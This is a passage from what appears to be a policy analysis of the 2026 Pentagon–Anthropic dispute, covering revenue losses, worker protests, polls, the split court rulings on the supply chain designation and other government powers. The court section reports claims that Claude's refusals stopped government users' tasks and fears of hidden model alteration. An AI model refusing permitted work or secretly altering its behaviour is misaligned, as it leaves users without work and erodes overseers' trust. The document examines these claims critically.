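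OpenAI said it had kept the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, although its contract is looser than the limits it listed publicly. The surveillance clause it added on March 2 covers personal data the government buys, the practice Amodei had singled out four days earlier. So the Pentagon accepted something close to one of Anthropic's limits from OpenAI while punishing Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get the clause, though critics had also attacked OpenAI's original wording. Michael sent his "very close" email two days after the clause was added, which makes it harder to explain the designation by the contract terms alone.

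OpenAI also opposed the punishment. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic, and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. This may have been generous, but it was also in OpenAI's interest. A company that wants its rival's contract can still oppose the government blacklisting suppliers over disagreements, since it could be blacklisted too.

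A wide range of groups and individuals supported Anthropic in its Washington court case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired senior officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians. TechNet (2026) filed with three other technology trade associations, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed as individuals. By April 22, when Anthropic submitted its main brief, no rival developer had joined that case under its own name, and no outside group had filed in support of the government. In October, Vincent reported, 17 former officials from both parties asked the full court to reconsider the September ruling, warning that it would "threaten all defense contractors".

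### What the refusal cost

When Anthropic sued in March, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) lists the losses and risks that Anthropic's executives described.

| Business lost or at risk | Amount |
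|---|---|
| Yearly sales from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million |
| Expected sales through a partner that chose a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project | over $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | about $180 million |
| A contract that a customer paused | $15 million |
| A contract that a financial technology company cut in half | $5 million |

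The first figure is far above the $2 million that the Pentagon had formally committed, because it includes contracts that Anthropic only expected to win. The other four total about $300 million, most of which was also business that Anthropic only hoped to win. Rao reached billions by estimating how many other customers would be frightened off. More than 100 customers had asked about the consequences of associating with the company. But Anthropic was seeking urgent protection from the court, so its executives had good reason to emphasize the worst case. The judges who refused to pause one of the designations in April called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

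Anthropic's revenue run rate then rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion in late May, when $300 million was less than three days' revenue. Rao had also warned that investors might lose confidence, but in May they invested $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, as Particle News reported.

More businesses were buying Claude too. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks which AI services its customers pay for. In April, a month after the designations, 34.4% of them paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). It was the first time Anthropic had led.

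In September, Anthropic was still claiming that the designation had cost it billions. Its fast growth doesn't disprove this. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If it would have been, say, $36.2 billion without the dispute, the company lost $3 billion in revenue. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what its revenue would have been, and even Anthropic can only estimate it.

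The Ramp figures have a similar problem. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of businesses had quadrupled in a year, but ten of those twelve months came before or during the month of the ultimatum. Claude was already winning customers for other reasons. Ramp also counts any business that pays any amount, so the financial technology company that halved its contract would still count as a customer. Businesses could also try Claude without leaving OpenAI, and in *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian reported that 16% were paying for both.

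The refusal may have won Anthropic some customers. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian suggests that choosing Claude was becoming a way to signal identity as well as a choice of software. A public stand against the Pentagon could strengthen that appeal, though there is no good estimate of how many customers it brought in. Kharazian also warns in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that switching between the two companies' models costs very little, so customers who came because of the refusal could easily leave.

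A shortage of computing power probably also limited Anthropic's losses. The company had more demand than it could easily serve and was renting capacity wherever it could find it. When a frightened bank delayed its order, Anthropic could sell the same computing time to someone else, whereas a company with idle data centres would have lost the money.

Anthropic could clearly afford to refuse in 2026, but refusing probably hurt the company, and some of the harm may come later. Its public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December and January, and it expected this business to reach several billion dollars a year within five years. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that government actions could still reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan adds that the company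 expects the risk to its reputation to remain regardless of how the lawsuits end.

### Would another company survive the same refusal?

Anthropic has shown that a frontier company with strong civilian demand can refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep growing. It had already entered national security work and made exceptions to its rules, so its refusal is evidence that a company can stop loosening its limits after it has started. The military still had access to AI and replaced most of its use of Claude in about six months. At most, the refusal changed which companies supplied the Pentagon and perhaps improved one clause in OpenAI's contract.

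The penalty Anthropic survived was also much milder than the one Hegseth first announced. Amazon and Google each own at least a tenth of Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and both are Pentagon contractors. If they had obeyed a ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, it might have lost the ability to train frontier models, which would count as ruin in the strict version of the claim. But the formal designation was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Then, on March 26, a California judge blocked the wider ban. The case therefore doesn't show whether a company could survive the penalty Hegseth first announced.

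Several other things made Anthropic unusual:

- Pentagon contracts, including the ones it only expected, were worth about 1% of its February run rate.
- It was the first frontier company on the classified networks, so the military needed months to replace it.
- It had no public shareholders in February, so its leaders didn't have to worry about a falling share price.
- Its two limits were narrow and easy to explain, and it was willing to do most other military work.
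- Trump and Hegseth attacked it publicly, which gave its lawyers evidence that the government was punishing it for its views.

A start-up that got half its sales from the Pentagon would have none of the first advantage and probably little of the second. It might also be warned in a private phone call and give in before outsiders heard of it.

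## What workers and the public think, and whether it matters

Most polls in early 2026 found that more Americans sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon, and hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to insist on the same two limits. Both companies signed classified agreements with the Pentagon anyway. In the decision rule, staff departures and lost customers are part of C, the cost of accepting the work. Opinions raise C only if people act on them by quitting, striking or taking their business elsewhere.

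### What AI workers told researchers

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a spring 2020 survey of people with AI skills at American companies, conducted for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. Of about 4,000 people emailed, 160 (4%) replied. Asked whether they "generally feel negative, neutral, or positive" about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, about 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and under a quarter negative.

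In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one of five invented Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the contract, compared with 42% of those who read about headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle. Average willingness was also lower for back-office software than for disaster relief, even though that software wouldn't hurt anyone. Perhaps it sounded dull, since people most often chose interesting problems as a benefit of Pentagon work.

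These groups were tiny. The 42% was eight people out of 19, so the true figure could be from about 23% to 64%. A headset is also very different from software that picks targets. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics.

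A larger survey by RAND got 1,178 replies, but its response rate was only 1.1%. CSET notes that most tech workers in both its own survey and RAND's were comfortable with Pentagon projects. People who strongly dislike the Pentagon may have ignored the invitation, although Aiken and colleagues tried one that didn't mention defence and it didn't increase the number of replies. There seems to be no comparable survey from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how common these views are at frontier AI companies now.

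The most useful answers for predicting drift are about what people would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all five versions, 36% said they would ask to join the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. Very few would resign or protest in public. An engineer who quietly avoids a project leaves it to a colleague who wants it, which hinders the company very little.

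### Why the polls disagree

Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, on February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. ITIF published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* reports a poll of 1,541 registered voters taken between March 8 and 12, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

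| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Do companies have a responsibility to limit how their technology is used, even if the government disagrees? | About two-thirds said yes |
| ITIF | Should companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | 53% for restrictions, 29% for full access |
| Change Research | If a company objects to a military use, who should decide? | 42% the company, 23% a compromise, 17% the military |
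| Change Research | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure |

Support for company limits fell when the question mentioned what the military would lose. Among Republicans, naming the two sides made a bigger difference. In the ITIF poll, 43% of them would let companies restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons. In another poll two weeks later, only 14% sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. The polls sampled different groups, and the dispute had escalated in between, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is that many Republicans were responding to Hegseth rather than to the limits themselves.

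In a March poll of 2,200 adults commissioned by ARI, an advocacy group, three-quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. ARI had a stake in the result, since one of its vice presidents had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. A survey by EMI-RS (2026), a market research firm, found support about evenly divided. The two limits were popular, but the size of the majority depends on the pollster and the method.

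The public is more divided on autonomous weapons than the three-quarters figure suggests. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 48% of Americans opposed developing them, and that support depended on the circumstances. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people did not reject military AI in general. Those who thought AI was beneficial in everyday life tended to support its military use too. Unexpectedly, those who saw more risk in AI also tended to support it.

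In a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 37% of voters said they would renew FISA, the law that governs foreign intelligence surveillance, only with restrictions on government purchases of personal data. Another 37% would not renew it at all. Many voters therefore share Amodei's worry about these purchases, but the poll was about what Congress should allow, and voters who want a stricter law may not want Anthropic to set the limits.

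People can also agree with Anthropic in a poll without caring much about the issue. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, and 64% of respondents shared it.

### What letters, resignations and boycotts achieved

Staff at Google and OpenAI protested repeatedly. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder. Dean had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position. Signers of a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands together, Engadget reported. This was a sensible aim, because the Pentagon can't use one company's agreement to pressure the other if both refuse. The number of signers grew from about 225 to nearly 900, according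 to Fortune (2026). Nearly 100 of them worked at OpenAI, Hvylya reported, citing The Atlantic.

| Action | People involved | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind letter against military customers, May 2024 | About 200 | Gave no meaningful response by August; Google dropped its weapons ban six months later |
| Letter to Jeff Dean, early 2026 | Over 100 | Google signed a classified deal in April |
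| "We Will Not Be Divided", early 2026 | Nearly 900 | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, then tightened its surveillance clause; Google signed in April |
| Caitlin Kalinowski leaves OpenAI, March 2026 | One | No known change |
| Letter against Google's classified deal, April 2026 | Over 600, later about 1,000 | Google kept the deal |
| DeepMind union drive, from May 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 staff covered | Google refused voluntary recognition |
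| Sofia Liguori leaves DeepMind, October 2026 | One | Google said it would not enforce a ban on criticism by former UK staff |

OpenAI's surveillance clause is the only change to military terms that staff, along with outside critics, might have influenced. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Google's April agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". That month a Google spokeswoman said the company was committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The staff had asked for something close to this, but a press statement doesn't bind the Pentagon.

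Kalinowski had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI. Liguori was a research engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she stopped working the day after Google's Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Her departure didn't take anyone off a military project. But she spoke out despite a contract that barred her for life from criticising the company, and Google backed down on that clause. This could matter later, because outsiders learn about secret work mostly from people who are free to talk.

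In May, 98% of the votes cast by the Communication Workers Union's members at Google DeepMind backed unionising, though the wider staff had no vote. The workers want Google to restore its 2018 ban, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Google declined to recognise the union but offered talks through a conciliation service (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The talks failed, and on November 12 two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

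Even if the union wins recognition, it may not be able to make Google bargain over its Pentagon contracts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that management now argues staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes. That argument is probably legally sound, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. A union could still organise people who are willing to stop work, and some DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop improving Gemini.

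Customers did less than the publicity suggested, and OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement. Claude reached first place among free apps in both Apple's and Google's stores during the dispute, according to Briefly, a news aggregator. But someone who downloads a free app may never pay for it, and there is no reliable public count of how many people left ChatGPT in protest.

### When staff have power

Staff can stop a contract when replacing the people who would leave costs more than the contract is worth. Calder, the invented company, expected its Pentagon contract to bring in $50 million a year in profit and side benefits. If losing a leading researcher costs Calder $5 million in recruitment and delay, eleven such resignations would make the contract a bad deal. More than 250 ordinary engineers would have to resign to have the same effect, if each costs $200,000 to replace. Once an official has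 threatened Calder, accepting the contract is worth $250 million, so 51 leading researchers would have to resign.

A company has to guess how many signers of a protest letter would leave, and which ones. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven after about 4,000 people signed a letter and about a dozen resigned. The 2026 letter against its classified deal had at most a quarter as many signers, and Google was much larger by then. Alphabet had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, so 1,000 signers would be roughly half a percent of its workforce.

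Current and former employees cited by Nolan say that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI have weakened the staff's bargaining power. But in July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers signed a demand for protection from layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. Many staff were therefore still willing to put pressure on management, though far fewer did so over the Pentagon. Some of those who didn't sign the Pentagon letter probably agreed with it but didn't think it would work, and others probably approved of the deal.

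Staff who object also have fewer places to go. In 2018 a researcher could leave Google for a leading laboratory that did no military work. Now every leading American developer does some, and even Anthropic wants to keep most of its own. An engineer who quits OpenAI over its Pentagon contract and joins Google still works for a company that does military work.

DeepMind's researchers still have some leverage. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, reports that the company is so worried about losing them that it has had no layoffs in years. But some of them want to organise now, before managers can say that AI has made researchers replaceable. They have good reason to hurry, because if AI tools let Calder's remaining staff take over most of a departing researcher's work, and losing one costs $1 million instead of $5 million, stopping the original contract takes 51 resignations instead of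 11.

### Should staff be able to stop a contract?

Many AI workers want to help the armed forces. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the best reason to take on a Pentagon project, about 65% of those who answered mentioned doing good, most often for their country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them, perhaps because the experience reassured them or because those who objected had never joined. Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has argued that a country owes the people it sends into danger the tools to do the job.

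People with ties to the armed forces don't all think companies should accept the Pentagon's terms, though. In the Change Research poll, voters from military families sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 44% to 35%.

The democratic objection is that a few hundred engineers shouldn't decide what an elected government can buy. One voter in the same poll compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to eat right-handed. The objection is stronger at DeepMind, where British staff could limit the American military without answering to American voters.

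This is a fair objection to some of the DeepMind workers' demands, but not all of them. If individuals could refuse a project, the company could still assign it to someone else. Making Google cancel its military contracts would go much further, but the Pentagon would still have seven other suppliers on its classified networks. Staff at one company can withhold their own work, but the government would lose access to AI only if workers at nearly every supplier refused together. Their letters have drawn nowhere near that much support.

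### How much opinion slows each kind of drift

Worker and public opinion has done almost nothing to stop companies from entering national security work, partly because most people don't object to it. A company that starts with paperwork or disaster relief will probably face little protest.

Worker and public opinion does somewhat more to keep companies from loosening their limits, at least those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI published limits on both when it announced its Pentagon agreement, and Google publicly endorsed similar ones. Either company would probably face a backlash if it openly dropped them. But staff and voters can't read most of the contracts, so a company can keep a popular limit on its website while signing a contract with a looser one.

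There is little sign that protest has affected companies' dependence on government sales. No letter in the table included a request to cap the government's share of a company's sales. Resignations could even make dependence more likely over time, because the people who feel most strongly leave first, leaving colleagues who are more comfortable with the work and fewer people to sign the next protest letter.

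## How far governments can control AI companies

The American government can pressure an AI company as its customer, regulator, licensor or part-owner. It can also compel the company to fill orders, or take it over if Congress passes a law allowing that. Between February and June 2026, the government excluded Anthropic from military work, threatened it with compulsion and took two of its models offline.

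| Government's role | What American law allows | Use on an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buy elsewhere, or exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
| Regulator | Enforce the rules that Congress and the states have passed | State safety laws; a voluntary federal accord |
| Licensor | Require a licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals | Anthropic, June 2026 |
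| Part-owner | Hold shares, with whatever rights the company agrees to | No known stake in a frontier AI company; about a tenth of Intel |
| Compulsion | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | Threatened against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Nationalisation | Take over a company if Congress passes a law, and pay for it | Never |

The table lists the powers roughly from weakest to strongest, but a weaker power can do a company more harm than a stronger one. Losing a licence, for example, can hurt a company far more than having the government as a small shareholder.

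### What the two supply chain laws bar

A government may stop buying from a company for almost any reason, and it can do so quickly. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes what happened after President Trump told agencies on February 27 to drop Anthropic. Among agencies with no plans to put Claude in a weapon, the Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

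Lin ruled for Anthropic, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. The harder question was whether it could also declare Anthropic a security risk and keep Claude out of other companies' work. Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10, dates from a 2010 defence bill, when Congress worried that a global computer industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives similar powers to other agencies too.

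| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to, take data from or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
| What the Pentagon may bar | Supplying its national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work |
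| What the law leaves alone | Other agencies, and contractors' unrelated business | Contractors' unrelated business |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

Under either law, the Pentagon must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

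Suppose a shipbuilder uses Claude to write software for a Navy command system, to analyse the Navy's maintenance data under contract, and to design civilian ferries. Section 3252 could keep Claude out of the command system. The 2018 act could also keep it out of the maintenance work. Neither law covers the ferry work, but Hegseth's February post did, because in it he told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

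The government conceded in court that no statute supported that wider ban, but Hegseth had not withdrawn the post by late August. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A court would struggle to detect this, since a contractor that loses a bid rarely learns all the reasons.

### Why two courts disagreed

Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's wider ban. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one.

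The laws' wording partly explains the difference. Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to hidden attacks, and saw nothing hidden about a company that argues openly over a contract. The 2018 act covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, a word that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that what Anthropic does matters, "not *why*" it does it. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk because it trained its model to refuse some tasks, even if it announced those limits in advance.

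Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the law's text and history that Congress was targeting hostile actors who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern. The concern is serious for other AI companies. The Pentagon could in principle use the same argument against OpenAI, which also trains its models to refuse some requests and keeps control of the safety software around them.

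The courts also drew different conclusions from largely the same facts. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. The majority thought these events left the Pentagon reasonably unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

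Lin discussed what appear to be the same incidents and found them minor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents are a reason to test Claude carefully before relying on it in battle, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage it.

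The government had also narrowed its claim about sabotage by the time Lin ruled. In court, it offered no evidence for the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings people can't fully inspect. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a future model before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

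The D.C. Circuit judges gave more weight to the uncertainty. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so under that test a company's protection would depend largely on whether officials trusted it.

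### Was it punishment for speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticising it, but the government may refuse to deal with a supplier over a contract term. Each court had to decide which had happened.

In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas concluded from the order of events that Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's final terms had caused the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. Officials made the designation only after he refused their final terms.

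Lin, however, found that Anthropic's limits had been in its terms for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance. Nobody in the record called the company a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute. Michael's memo then listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. In a later filing, the government said that Anthropic could have secretly altered its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have kept the company from being labeled a risk.

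The dates can't settle the question, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it supports Lin's explanation, since an official who cared only about contract terms would have had no need to mention the press. The breadth of the original ban also supports Lin, because a customer that dislikes a contract can decline to sign it without telling thousands of other companies to cut their ties. Katsas's explanation is more convincing for the narrower exclusion, which mainly stops the Pentagon from getting Claude through its contractors after it has stopped buying Claude directly.

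The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that because the government had shown no emergency, it should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. The 2018 act allows notice and the chance to respond to be delayed when an urgent national security interest requires it.

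### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

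The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse said the full court would probably take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. This suggests that the September ruling may not last, though three cases are a small sample.

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but contractors can use it in work for other customers and civilian agencies can buy it. Lin's ruling may not last. The government had already appealed her earlier, temporary order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

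Even Thayer, who filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington, agreed with Lin that invoking national security can't be enough to end judicial review.

### Regulation, voluntary and otherwise

Federal law does not yet require approval before a company releases a new model. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not decide which models they may release.

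The federal government has so far relied mostly on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

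The accord is voluntary, but the companies had reasons to sign it regardless of their views on auditors. The D.C. Circuit had upheld Anthropic's exclusion four days earlier. Planet Labs, a satellite company, likewise withheld its images of the Middle East after a "voluntary" request from a government that licensed it and bought from it. But Amodei has called for outside testing of frontier models, so Anthropic's agreement isn't good evidence that anyone forced the company to sign.

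Congress is considering stronger government powers over AI companies. On December 4, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
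| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These powers could prevent a disaster, but they could also help officials win unrelated arguments. Suppose Calder, the invented company with a ban on targeting, needs approval for a model that will earn $100 million a month in profit. An official who wants the ban gone could put pressure on Calder without rejecting the model, by taking three extra months to read the safety file. The delay would cost Calder $300 million, ten times the yearly profit on the Pentagon contract it was offered. Fixed deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal would make such pressure harder to apply, but would also give the regulator less time to study a model that is dangerous.

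### The export control of June 2026

An export control requires a licence before a technology reaches a foreign country or a foreign national. In June 2026 the government used one against Anthropic, which had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that Indian developers lost access to the models overnight. The models stayed offline for over two weeks.

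Export controls can affect Americans too. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A company that serves millions of people online can't easily check each user's nationality, and some of its own engineers may be foreign nationals. The surest way to comply may therefore be to switch the model off for everyone.

By mid-June Anthropic had already lost most of its Pentagon work, so officials had little military business left to threaten. The export control affected the company's civilian customers instead. At its late-May run rate, Anthropic took in about $900 million a week. If the two models earned half of that and their customers bought nothing else from Anthropic during the outage, two weeks would have cost the company about $900 million in revenue. The true figure was probably lower, because some customers could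 use older models. But even a tenth of that estimate would be 45 times the amount the Pentagon had formally committed under its agreement with Anthropic.

Courts also offer less protection here. Congress exempted decisions under the main export control law from most of the usual rules that let companies challenge an agency. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that takes time. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued. That was fast for a court, but the June outage lasted about as long.

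Officials may impose export controls because of a real danger. A model that can find serious flaws in software, for example, could do great harm in the wrong hands. But export licences can also come with conditions that have little to do with security. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences.

Cutting off foreign access to AI models hurts the United States because foreign customers learn not to rely on its companies. A bank in Mumbai that lost access to its AI model overnight has a good reason to keep a second supplier that the US government can't cut off.

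### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, using $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the shares gave it little formal control.

A small holding can give much more control if the terms allow it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

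Buying a stake in a frontier AI company would be expensive. A tenth of Anthropic would have cost about $96 billion at its May 2026 valuation, nearly eleven times the price of the Intel stake. A government would be more likely to ask for shares in exchange for something the company needs, as the US government did with Intel. For an AI company, that could be an export licence or a loan guarantee for data centres.

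Federal ownership could also weaken safety regulation. If the government owned a tenth of Calder, strict rules that delayed Calder's next model would reduce the value of the government's shares.

### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to supply a model?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept certain government orders and fill them before anyone else's. The Pentagon uses this power on roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. In 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

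The government has used the Defense Production Act on AI companies only to collect information. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the act to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In February 2026, Hegseth went much further by threatening to use the act to obtain Claude without its limits. Lin observed that this was inconsistent with Hegseth's other threat, a supply chain risk designation, because the first treats Claude as essential to national security and the second as a danger.

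Whether the act could force a company to supply a model depends on what the government orders. If the Pentagon ordered more of the Claude it already uses, on Anthropic's usual terms, Anthropic would probably have to comply, and to serve the Pentagon first if computing power ran short.

The government's power to order the same model without the contract's limits is less certain. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the rule concerns matters such as price and payment, and that Anthropic already writes different limits for different government customers. No court has decided this. A government win would matter a great deal, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two disputed limits.

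The government's position is weakest if it wants a company to change the model itself. According to Anthropic's evidence, Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so removing its trained refusals would mean training a replacement model. Commerce Department rules under the Defense Production Act also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Officials might answer that Anthropic has already made special versions for classified work, and that one more is a small change. General Motors didn't normally make ventilators either, but it was already preparing to when the government ordered them, so that case didn't test how far the act can go against a company that objects.

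A company could also argue that the First Amendment protects it from having to write software it disagrees with. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI tried to use a different law to make it write software for unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, leaving the question open.

Even if the Pentagon won in court, it might not get a good model. Training one takes skilled people, and the act can't stop them from resigning. If the remaining staff did the minimum, officials might not discover the model's weaknesses until soldiers were using it.

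### Nationalisation

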